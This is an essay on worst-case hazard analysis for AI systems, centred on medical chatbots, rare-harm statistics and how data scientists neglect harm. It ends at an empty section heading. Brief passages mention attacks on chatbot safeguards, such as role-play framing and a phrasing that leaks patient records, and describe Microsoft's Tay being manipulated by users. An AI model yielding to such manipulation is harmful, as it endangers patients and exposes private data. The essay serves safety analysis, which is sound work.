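# Asking what the worst outcome of an AI system could be before testing whether it works

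## What it means to ask about the worst outcome first

Before building an AI system, or at least before testing it, a team can ask what the worst result of using it could be and work out how that result could come about. The team then uses the answer to decide what to build, restrict and test. This practice comes from safety engineering and software security, and it is older than the usual way of evaluating AI systems, which starts by checking whether the system does its job. Security specialists call their version threat modelling, safety engineers call theirs hazard analysis, and the two groups disagree about which suits AI better.

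The intended function of an AI system is what its developers built it to do for the users and conditions they had in mind. For a chatbot that answers patients' medical questions, that function is to give correct medical information in plain language. A developer can ask whether the chatbot answers correctly, and can also ask what the worst outcome of someone using it could be. One answer is that a person having a severe asthma attack describes the symptoms, reads that a doctor's appointment tomorrow will do, stays at home and dies.

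To measure correctness, the developer collects questions with known answers, for example from medical licensing exams, and reports the percentage the system gets right. Every question counts equally. To find out what could happen to the asthma patient, the developer needs to collect messages that describe emergencies, decide in advance which errors could kill, and score each answer by what the patient is likely to do after reading it.

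Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, built a test along these lines for ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. They assembled 150 patients' questions about breathing problems, a third of which described situations that call for immediate emergency care. Before any chatbot answered, a panel of clinicians wrote down which warning signs each answer must mention, how urgent its advice must be and which errors could plausibly hurt someone. Physicians then scored accuracy and safety separately. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 96% of the low-risk questions and 78% of the high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 fell from 88% to 58%. On the high-risk questions, the three chatbots advised too little urgency (under-triage) in 8%, 16% and 22% of cases. With only fifty questions in that group,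 8% is four answers, so the percentages are rough.

The separate safety score mattered less than one might expect. Only three of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers were accurate and still unacceptable, and the other two chatbots gave three and four such answers. The researchers found most of the danger because they had deliberately made a third of the test questions emergencies. A test of everyday patient questions would probably have included few emergencies, and all three chatbots would have looked better.

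A harm test can also detect what an answer leaves out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 cases based on real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions for the harm of taking or omitting them. Depending on the model, advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than four fifths of the severe errors. A multiple-choice exam can hardly detect omissions, because it lists the right answer. The rates may be too high, since the scoring often counted an action as missing when an answer implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model, which suggests that the worst outcome of not building a system matters too.

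### Harm, hazard, threat, misuse

A harm, or loss, is an outcome that someone affected by the system has reason to want prevented. Examples include the asthma patient's death, a stranger reading a patient's medical history, and a wasted night in an emergency department. Engineers define harm about as broadly. RVS's *Definitions*, part of a text on system safety, includes injury, death, damage to property and the environment, and any other loss that regulators or stakeholders consider harmful.

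A hazard is an earlier state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, whether or not anyone intends it. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it as a state that leads to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. For the chatbot, a hazard is having answered a message describing an emergency with advice to wait. The developers can do something about that advice, although whether anybody dies depends on things they cannot control, such as whether the patient is alone or whether a relative insists on an ambulance.

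Hazards and failures overlap only in part. RVS give the example of a car whose engine loses some power, which is a failure but generally not dangerous. They also describe a car driving too fast for the conditions, which is dangerous even though every part works. Similarly, a chatbot that gets the year of a drug's approval wrong has failed harmlessly. One that accurately explains asthma for six paragraphs and only mentions calling an ambulance in the seventh is a hazard, even though it has made no factual error.

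A threat is a way someone could deliberately attack the system or use it to cause harm, such as by getting the chatbot to reveal other patients' conversations. Some security people also use the word for the attacker, as Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* points out. Misuse is use of a system for a purpose or in a way its developers did not intend, whether or not the user is malicious. A poisoner who asks about lethal doses misuses the chatbot, and so does a father who applies its advice for adults to a feverish baby.

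Severity is how bad a harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. Risk managers have traditionally multiplied the two to decide what to deal with first. Suppose a team scores a death at 1,000 and a needless clinic visit at 1, and expects its chatbot to give fatal advice once in a million conversations and cause a needless visit once in a hundred. The products are 0.001 and 0.01, so the needless visits rank as ten times more pressing. But at ten million conversations a day, the chatbot would give fatal advice ten times a day. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against the multiplication for this reason. It recommends setting priorities by severity and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare and severe failures and automatic controls for frequent ones.

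The inputs, and how people read them, are to blame more than the arithmetic. A score of 1,000 was too low for a death, and people tend to read "one in a million" as "never". Microsoft's rule also has a drawback, because an imaginative enough team can find a catastrophe in almost any product, and then it needs some estimate of likelihood to decide which catastrophes to spend the month on. Judgments of severity are also imprecise. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of language models graded medical answers for harm, and one model's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average.

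### Three routes to a bad outcome

*If the AI-enabled system did not work as intended*, a Principles into Practice training card for British defence developers, includes a question about the worst thing that could happen. The question is good, but it leaves out a system that works exactly as intended and still hurts people. A fuller search covers system failure, misuse or attack, and harm from a system that does what its developers wanted.

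Recorded incidents support this. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) derived six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses. Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a new random sample of 200 cases. Two of the six mechanisms fall under each of the three routes.

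Hoffmann divides the route of failure into AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, and failures of human oversight. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set home care hours for people with disabilities mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Oversight also failed at the testing company ETS, which used voice recognition to catch people sitting an English test for somebody else. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before ETS voided a result, and they voided more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled visas based on ETS's list. A plan to have a human check the output therefore adds another part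 that can fail.

Misuse happens through two mechanisms, malicious use and attacks on the system. Hoffmann describes how antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search matched the words of a query to the words beside a picture, and because no such product existed, the ovens appeared at the top of the results. Attackers more often target the safeguards of chatbots, using prompts that get a model to break its own rules. A medical chatbot is open to both mechanisms. A poisoner could use it maliciously by asking a plain question, or attack its safeguards by claiming to be writing a novel.

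Systems that work can also cause harm. Starbucks introduced software to save money by matching workers' shifts to predicted customer numbers, and workers got schedules that changed at short notice and weekly hours that swung up and down. In Chicago, the police installed ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire. Officers responded to its alerts about 70 times a day, and they took longer than before to reach people who had called the emergency number. Hoffmann calls this integration harm, in which an otherwise functional system causes damage through the setting where it is used. Harm by design also comes from systems that work, such as an app that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. For the medical chatbot, one might imagine a clinic that closes its telephone line because the chatbot is so good, which would harm a patient who cannot type in a way that no accuracy test would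 detect.

In the random sample, Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism, though one incident can involve several mechanisms. These proportions are a poor basis for planning because the database depends on what journalists report. Hoffmann suspects that it undercounts integration harm, which is less newsworthy than a fake pornographic video. Harms that build up slowly, such as people losing the habit of seeing a doctor, rarely appear as incidents.

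### The order of work

The team begins by naming the outcomes it will not accept. For the chatbot, these might include a patient delaying emergency care because of its advice, someone taking a dangerous dose, a suicidal person getting a suicide method but no help, and a stranger seeing a patient's medical history. Microsoft similarly advises teams to state first what needs protection, including users' safety and trust, and then which actions the system should never take.

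Next the team traces how each outcome could arise, along all three routes. For example, the patient mentions the wheezing but not that four puffs of the inhaler did nothing, and the chatbot does not ask. It advises seeking help "if symptoms worsen", and the patient decides that they have not, because they have been this bad for an hour. Engineers' formal methods for this tracing include FMEA, which goes through a system part by part, and STPA, which works backwards from the losses. Neither this kind of story nor STPA requires a finished product. STPA can start before a detailed design exists, according to the slides of a *UMich Aero Lecture*.

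Once the team has written down the routes, it decides whether to build the system and what to restrict. It may drop children's doses, or have the chatbot hand every message about chest pain to a nurse. Adam Shostack, a security engineer who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, lists the options as mitigating a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) gives the example of a company that stops collecting pictures of identity cards at sign-up, because it never uses them again and would have to guard them for ever. Such decisions are easier to make at this stage. Shostack compares making them late to moving concrete after someone has poured it, and adds that when problems are discovered late, people tend to end up arguing about priority.

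Some routes will remain open, and the team writes tests for those. These tests need as much care as any other measurement, as a dispute over ChatGPT Health shows. OpenAI launched this health service in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) soon reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it advised too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies. However, all 64 responses came from variants of four case descriptions, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The prompt also told the chatbot to pick one of four letters and not to ask questions.

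Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the same four descriptions. Under-triage was 17% in the original format and 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in free text. Requiring the models to choose a letter in response to that same message reduced it to 21%. All the free-text "errors" were advice to see someone the same day, which the graders had classified as "within 24–48 hours". In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that it is safe. But the figure of one half is a poor estimate of how often such chatbots miss emergencies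 in use.

Restrictions need tests as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health the case of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner pointing to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message, the banner appeared in none of the responses.

The team tests the intended function only after this. That test is still necessary, because a chatbot that sends every caller to the emergency department would pass any test for under-triage without helping anyone.

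### Origins and the four questions

Hazard analysis developed in safety engineering after the Second World War. The *STPA Primer* of 2013 dates most of the traditional techniques to about fifty years earlier. Software security practitioners began using the idea in the 1990s. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote a paper at Microsoft in 1999 on the threats to the company's products, and between 2006 and 2014 Shostack reduced the practice to four questions that now organise much of it.

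Shostack worded the four questions with some care. "What are we working on?" limits a team to the part it can still change, whereas "building" would include everything that already exists. "What can go wrong?" avoids the word "threat", so people can answer without a security vocabulary. "What are we going to do about it?" allows for dropping a feature as well as repairing it. The last question is "Did we do a good job?", which the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens to a "good enough" job.

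The four questions do not cover severity. A team can answer them honestly by listing forty small defects and still miss the case of the asthma patient. This is a reason to name the unacceptable outcomes first.

### Where the ideas come from

Developers often reply that they cannot anticipate everything. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, takes this as a decision to anticipate nothing, and in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* he suggests three ways to look for harms. Developers can start with past incidents. Anyone planning a system that allocates care, for example, can read about what happened in Arkansas. They can also vary their own assumptions. Hammond imagines Facebook funded by subscriptions. It would no longer need to keep people on the site, which shows how much of the danger of addiction comes from the business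 model. Finally, developers can ask people who know the field to write good and bad scenarios. For the chatbot, those people would be emergency nurses. Hammond admits that any of these methods may turn up nothing.

Varying an assumption can be very useful, though. Medical benchmarks assume that the model receives the whole case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, dropped that assumption in an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain. Given the full written cases, three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models about the same cases named one less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than a control group that used whatever it normally would, mostly web searches. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary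 information. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old by now, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, a team could have suspected before running any tests that a model would do worse with a patient than alone.

### How this differs from red-teaming

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack or provoke an existing system to find its failures. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed practitioners and watched three public events. They describe the usual procedure for generative AI as gathering a group of critical thinkers, giving them access to the system, inviting them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and using what they find to improve the model and test later ones. Red-teaming comes late because participants need access to a system. Singh and colleagues complain that members of the public who take part can judge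 finished systems but have no say in those still being developed. Military red teams also attack plans and organisations, which brings them closer to asking about the worst outcome first.

Someone must also have decided what counts as undesirable. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians put 222 patient questions to four public chatbots, now outdated, and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. These figures are useful, and discussion alone could not have produced them. But the physicians were looking for bad advice, in chatbots that millions of people were already using. They would not have found the case of the clinic that closed its telephone line, because nothing the chatbot wrote would have been wrong.

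## How data scientists are trained to test a model and what this leaves out

A data scientist usually starts with what the model is meant to do. Suppose a clinic wants a model that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine, so that its nurses can read the urgent ones first. The data scientist first chooses a target, what the model should predict, and a metric, the number used to measure success. The clinic knows which past messages its nurses marked urgent, so those marks become the target. The metric might be accuracy, the percentage of messages on which the model and the nurse agree.

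Next, the data scientist splits the old messages into three sets. Out of 100,000, perhaps 80,000 go into a training set, which determines the model's parameters. The data scientist uses a validation set of 10,000 to choose between versions of the model, and keeps the last 10,000 as a test set for one check at the end. A separate test set is needed because a flexible model can memorise its training messages, and the best of fifty versions on the validation set will have scored well partly by luck. Only messages that were not used to train or choose the model give a fair estimate of how it will do on new messages of the same kind.

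The model also has to beat a baseline, a simple rule that the clinic could have used instead. If 2% of messages are urgent, a rule that calls everything routine is 98% accurate. A model with 99% accuracy makes half as many errors and looks like a success. But in a test set of 10,000 messages, 200 are urgent and the model makes 100 errors. If every error is an urgent message that the model called routine, it misses half of the urgent messages.

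Data scientists learn about this trap early, and a good one would also report the share of urgent messages that the model catches. But in that figure, a missed stroke counts the same as a missed request for antibiotics. If a nurse overlooked a stroke and marked the message routine, a model that also overlooks it is counted as correct.

If the model passes, the clinic may run an A/B test. The clinic uses the model for a randomly chosen half of its patients, keeps the old system for the rest, and compares the two groups on a result such as the average time to a reply.

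Every step after the first depends on the choice of target and metric. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) makes this point about cross-validation, in which a data scientist splits the data several times, holding out a different part each time. The results are only as meaningful as the model's set-up, which depends in turn on how meaningful the underlying measurements are.

A model can be trained and tested on all the usual sets and still be published with hundreds of errors in its predictions. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (Thomas, 2026) describes a paper in *Nature Communications* in which researchers used 22 million enzymes to train and test a model that predicts what an enzyme does. They then applied it to 450 enzymes of unknown function and checked three of the predictions in the laboratory. Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist who had studied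 one of the 450 for more than ten years, saw that the model had given it a function she had already disproved. She went through the other predictions and found hundreds of errors. A public database already listed 135 of the supposedly new results, and the model had assigned one narrow function to twelve different enzymes. Some of this was careless by the field's own standards, but it took someone who knew the enzymes to notice, and she came across the paper by chance.

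### What a hypothesis test can show

To judge the clinic's A/B test, a data scientist starts from the null hypothesis that the model makes no difference to how long patients wait for a reply. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Suppose replies come 40 minutes sooner on average with the model, and the p-value is 0.01. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the clinic has decent evidence that the model speeds up replies on average.

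The clinic still doesn't know whether a patient with a stroke waited three days, because nobody recorded that. The average wait could even fall while such cases became more common, if nurses answered many people faster and a few far too late. A harm that nobody stated is never tested, because a hypothesis test can only compare outcomes that somebody decided to measure.

A harm can be hard to test for even after it has been stated. Suppose delayed care kills one patient in 100,000 under the old system and two in 100,000 under the new one. With 10,000 patients in each group, the clinic should expect 0.1 deaths in one and 0.2 in the other, so it will most likely see none. People do report such results as "no difference in mortality", which is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% threshold, the clinic would need about 2.4 million patients in each group, and about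 70 patients across both groups would die from delayed care during the experiment.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

Testing before release seems safer because a dangerous answer in a test can't kill anyone. Suppose the developers of the medical chatbot run 10,000 test conversations and find no dangerous answer. How often could the chatbot still give one?

Let p be the probability of a dangerous answer in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing none in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

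(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

With 10,000 clean conversations, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At a million conversations a day, that is 300 dangerous answers a day. The true rate may well be much lower, and could be zero, but the developers cannot rule out 300 a day from this test. To rule out more than one a day, they would need three million clean conversations. A single failure among them would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

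The developers can do better by asking about the worst outcome first. Suppose one message in a hundred describes an emergency, and the answers they fear are replies to emergencies. Their 10,000 everyday conversations then contained about 100 emergencies, so the bound on the failure rate in emergencies is 3%. A million conversations a day include 10,000 emergencies, and 3% of those is again 300. If all 10,000 test conversations had been emergencies and the developers had found no failure, the bound would be 0.03% of 10,000, or three a day, which is a hundred times lower for the same number of test conversations. Xiao and colleagues gained some of this advantage by making a third of their questions emergencies, but with fifty such questions, even a perfect score would have left a bound of about 6%.

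The calculation is also valid only if the graders can recognise a dangerous answer. If they only look for false statements, they will pass an answer that explains asthma for six paragraphs and doesn't mention the ambulance until the seventh. The test cases also need to be independent of each other. Developers who test ten thousand rewordings of four cases learn a lot about those four but little about any others.

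### When users choose the inputs

The rule of three also requires the test conversations to be a random sample of the conversations after release. Developers can rarely guarantee this. They may have collected the test questions in summer and released the chatbot in flu season, or taken the questions from a forum whose members write long, careful messages. The bound then applies to a different population from the chatbot's actual users.

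Attackers can make rare failures common because they look for them on purpose. If one phrasing in ten million makes the chatbot reveal another patient's records, a random test of 10,000 conversations has about a one in a thousand chance of including it. An attacker who finds the phrasing can use it a thousand times a day and publish it for others. The failure rate then depends on how many people want the records, and more random testing would not have predicted that rate.

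Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example. *Contemporary Machine Learning Risk Management*, a chapter from an O'Reilly book co-written by the data scientist Patrick Hall, describes how Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from what people wrote to it. Its designers had considered hostile users to some extent, since they had prepared fixed answers on some inflammatory subjects. But Twitter users fed it racist and sexual messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and 96,000 tweets. Because Tay kept learning after its release, the system Microsoft shut down was no longer the one it had tested.

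Small research projects can run into the same thing. For *That's important, but...* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student in language processing who had put a prototype online with a paper. The student expected few visitors, as is usual for research demonstrations. Instead, people sent the prototype more than a million adversarial inputs, written to make it fail. That was far more than the student could have written for a test set. The student spent nights debugging the prototype and answering critics on Twitter, and eventually published a disclaimer.

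### What researchers write about harm

Data scientists pick up their habits partly from published papers. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They went through more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, noting every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only two papers mentioned possible negative effects, one of them in passing.

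Pairs of readers checked 40% of the papers independently and agreed well on the question of negative effects, so the 98% is probably accurate. However, it covers only famous papers, which tend to introduce general methods. A paper about predicting which prisoners will reoffend might have included more about such effects. All 100 papers also date from before 2020, when NeurIPS changed its rules.

That year the conference required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Authors could write that this did not apply to them if they thought so. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the sections from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words. Around 10% of the papers effectively opted out, some with the two words "Not applicable", including 25% of theoretical papers and 2% of papers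 on applications. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. On average, authors used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure of candour, since "this reduces negative effects" counts as negative, but these are consistent with authors wanting reviewers to like their papers.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after a year because authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom in where to discuss impacts. In 2021 it replaced the section with a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. The conference also began publishing ethics guidelines, and *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022) notes that the conference could now reject papers on ethical grounds.

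The rules are similar today. NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but not a separate section, though it still tells authors to consider negative impacts. Under its code of ethics, researchers should consider whether their technology could foreseeably hurt or kill someone through normal use, side effects or misuse. This is close to asking for the worst outcome, and it covers most of the ways that outcome could come about. The checklist is less demanding. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares models that predict the time until an event such as a death, answers the checklist's question on impact by stating that its analysis has no obvious or direct links to potential harms. The guidance printed beside the question makes this answer easy to give, since it says that the conference expects many papers to be foundational research and asks authors to report negative applications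 only where there is a "direct path" to them.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) provides the most recent large count. It analyses the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference that publishes its authors' answers. One compulsory question is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" In the main part of the conference, 53% of authors answered "no" or "not applicable". Only 223 "no" answers had the explanation field that the paper examined, so most of the 53% seem to have ticked "not applicable". Of the authors who answered "no", 17% left the explanation blank, a higher share than for any other question.

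This 53% and the earlier 98% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the field has improved a lot, though it probably has improved. Birhane and colleagues read the papers themselves, whereas Jinnath and Zhao counted what authors ticked. Some authors who ticked "yes" pointed to a section on limitations that discussed only technical details. The conferences and subjects also differ.

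### What happens before the writing

Researchers write an impact statement at the end of a project, after they have built the model. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) lists as one obstacle the lack of an established way to reflect on ethical implications while researchers can still change direction.

Interviews by Do and colleagues support this. They spoke for 30 to 45 minutes each with 20 computer scientists who worked on applied subjects at ten North American research universities. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had experienced such consequences themselves. Yet none looked for them unprompted. They thought about them when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Four said they spent no time considering them.

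Some of the researchers said the question hardly arose because their research aimed to do good. Others thought nobody would bother to misuse a prototype, though none could say when a project would become serious enough to examine. (A drug-design company has made a similar admission about its own model.) Several relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems. In the United States, these boards protect study participants, and federal rules exclude effects on society at large from their review. Doctoral students relied on their supervisors, while some professors assumed the students had learned about ethics in a course.

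Twenty people are too few for reliable percentages, and academics have fewer users than companies do. A company with its own staff for preventing harm might do better. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed such an organisation for about 22 hours between April and November 2023. RAI stands for responsible AI, the usual corporate term for work on fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. The organisation had a governance team that wrote templates and training material and coached data scientists individually. The researchers sat in on the governance team's meetings, eight project team meetings and four working sessions in which a governance team member helped a data scientist. They also interviewed people from both the governance and project teams.

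The coaching had little effect. A data scientist filling in a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed the one on data sources, which she needed for her current task. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, another data scientist immediately said there were none for this project. One team filled in its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is part of the reason, because people have learned from it that harm from AI means bias by race or gender, and someone whose model involves neither then concludes that there is nothing to discuss.

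These observations come from one organisation. The researchers could not record the meetings they attended, so they relied on notes. They did not observe daily work, where people may have talked differently. They had also come to help the governance team, so they were not neutral about whether its templates mattered. Some of the dismissals may have been right. A model that forecasts a warehouse's demand for cardboard probably needs only a short answer, but a data scientist who answers before thinking will give the same short answer for a model that decides who gets a loan. The researchers later ran a controlled experiment to test whether vivid stories of harm could make people stop and think.

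### Courses and warning labels

The evidence on how widely universities teach ethics is mixed. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites one survey in which only 12% of technical machine-learning courses had any content on ethics, and another in which 33% of 250 programmes required a separate ethics course. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) found more ethics teaching. It surveyed computer science students in Canada and the United States and looked up the degree requirements at the universities that most of them attended. Of these universities, 56% required a separate ethics course, and all but one of the rest had compulsory ethics modules.

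Both can be true, because the survey of 250 programmes left out ethics teaching inside technical courses, and the students who answered a questionnaire about ethics and jobs may come from universities that take the subject seriously. More importantly, a student can pass a compulsory ethics course one term, take a machine-learning course that doesn't cover ethics the next, and never connect the two.

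Courses on AI in health have a similar gap. *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (Giancotti, Santucci and colleagues, 2026) examined what 36 American programmes advertise. Twenty-nine covered ethics, but only eight covered where clinical data come from, which is where failures of medical AI have often begun. A graduate of one of the other 28 might have studied justice in medicine and still train the clinic's model on the nurses' old marks without asking how tired the nurses were. Programmes teach a lot that they don't advertise, so the real number may be higher than eight.

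Thurlby and Di Cara proposed Data Hazards in 2021, after running a discussion group on data ethics, to bring the question of harm into technical work. In *Data Hazards*, they argued that data scientists lack the training, incentives and support to consider the effects of their research by themselves, and are particularly reluctant to do so while the research is still abstract. They therefore asked data scientists to imagine worst-case scenarios. Researchers can be frank about their own projects more easily this way because they don't have to predict that the worst case will happen.

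The project's labels are modelled on the warning labels on chemicals. The first ones included "Automates decision-making", "Classifies or ranks people", "Reinforces existing biases" and "Threatens privacy". By 2023 there were eleven, each with examples and possible safety measures, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), which compares them to the warning on a bottle of bleach, a product people keep using but are warned to handle with care.

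To apply the labels, a data scientist lists the possible uses of a technology and the people each use would affect, then imagines how it could hurt them in the worst case. The data scientist chooses labels only after doing this, and also looks for scenarios that no label covers. For the clinic's model, one use is to order the nurses' queue. Another, which a manager may later suggest, is to answer routine messages automatically. The people affected include patients who play down their symptoms. In the worst case, someone having a stroke writes that their arm "feels a bit funny" and gets an automatic reply about sleeping positions. The labels on automated decisions and on ranking people both fit. None of the first labels covers nurses who gradually stop looking at the routine queue because the model is usually right.

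Thurlby and Di Cara also planned workshops in which a data scientist presents a project to people from other fields and then listens while they discuss its hazards. The data scientist may answer factual questions but may not defend the project until the discussion is over. This rule seems to address the problem Nahar and colleagues saw, since nobody can end the discussion by announcing that there are no concerns.

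The labels take little time and few resources to teach with, and they start from the technical work. They are less useful for setting priorities. "Difficult to interpret" applies to almost every large neural network, whether it recommends films or doses of insulin, and a label does not show how severe the harm would be. Thurlby and Di Cara meant the labels for early-stage research and warn against relying on them for mature technology, where developers should involve the people it will affect.

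### Is data science scientific enough?

In *Keeping Science in Data Science with Patrick Hall*, an interview on the Pondering AI podcast, Hall argues that what is usually called data science "is not science". He says people put whatever data they have into a model they do not understand, then check its accuracy on another sample of the same data. If the result disappoints them, they change the hypothesis. Hall wants them to write down a hypothesis about the model's intended real-world effect and keep it unchanged. They should then use a model they can understand, where the problem allows it, and run a real test such as an A/B test.

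If he is right, data scientists overlook the question of harm because they choose poor hypotheses, such as "this neural network beats that one", and not because they follow the scientific method. Real World Data Science's *Keeping the Science in Data Science* (2025) takes a similar view, describing science as the whole process of forming a question, gathering suitable data and learning from them, whatever the statistical technique.

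Much of this is convincing. The clinic could test the hypothesis that its model sends fewer than one in a thousand stroke messages to the routine queue. By the rule of three, the hypothesis would be supported if the model made no errors on 3,000 varied stroke messages. This test would be as scientific as any other, and far more useful than another decimal place of accuracy.

But Hall's recipe, taken literally, covers only the intended effect. The clinic could follow it, show that patients get faster replies, and never think of strokes. Someone has to think of the stroke hypothesis before anyone can test it, and statistics courses teach people much more about testing hypotheses than about finding them. Hall himself looks beyond the intended effect. At the end of the interview, he says a developer should care about safety first, then legality, then performance in the real world, and then results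 on test data. The standard workflow takes these up in nearly the reverse order. He also says that people tend to think of legal problems at the very last stage of a project, when a lawyer has to tell the data scientists to stop.

### The case for narrow focus

There is also a case for letting data scientists concentrate on their metric. Rachel Thomas, a critic of careless benchmarks, credits a well-designed competition with much of the success of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The competition has run since the 1990s, with one clear task and a well-funded committee that took care to keep the answers out of the training data. Researchers could concentrate on a single number because other people had spent decades making sure it was meaningful. A yearly essay from every team on the misuse of proteins probably would not have helped. Likewise, a mathematician who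 proves that an algorithm converges faster has little to say about who might be hurt, and the quarter of theoretical authors who opted out of writing about harms in 2020 may have avoided unnecessary work.

Birhane and colleagues list common defences of this omission: long-term effects are too hard to predict, social effects are outside machine-learning researchers' expertise, and the blame belongs to whoever deploys a system with bad data. The point about expertise has some merit. An emergency nurse will be better than a data scientist at thinking of worst cases for the clinic, and de Crécy-Lagard saw at once what the builders of the enzyme model had missed.

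The work of testing a model can be divided, as long as someone is actually assigned the part that data scientists aren't trained to do. Large banks call this model risk management, and they follow guidance that the US Federal Reserve issued after the 2008 financial crisis. O'Reilly explains that developers are the first line of defence, followed by validators and auditors who did not build the model and have the power to change it. A named executive is accountable for failures, and that person's pay may depend on how the models behave. The chapter recommends this partly because, in practice, nobody takes responsibility for a risk that is assigned to everyone.

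The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed assumed that ethics boards, supervisors or policymakers would consider the effects of their work on society. But ethics boards may not consider these effects, and the supervisors and policymakers had not agreed to do so. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed did have a team for this job, but the team relied on data scientists to describe what they were building and whom it could affect. A data scientist could leave those parts of the form blank and continue working.

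## A drug-design model whose makers had not considered misuse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for new drugs, mostly for rare diseases. It first thought about how someone could misuse its software because the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited it to explain at a 2021 meeting how people could misuse AI for drug discovery. The laboratory holds this meeting every two years for scientists and disarmament experts to discuss how new techniques could affect the treaties against these weapons.

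In Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Sean Ekins, the chief executive, admits that part of the meeting's attraction was a trip to Switzerland, though it was held on Zoom. Neither he nor Fabio Urbina, the scientist who programmed the software, had an answer ready to the question of misuse. Ekins's slides for an April 2025 talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, reproduce the start of a commentary that the two men published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with two security specialists. They wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us".

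### Why the question had not come up

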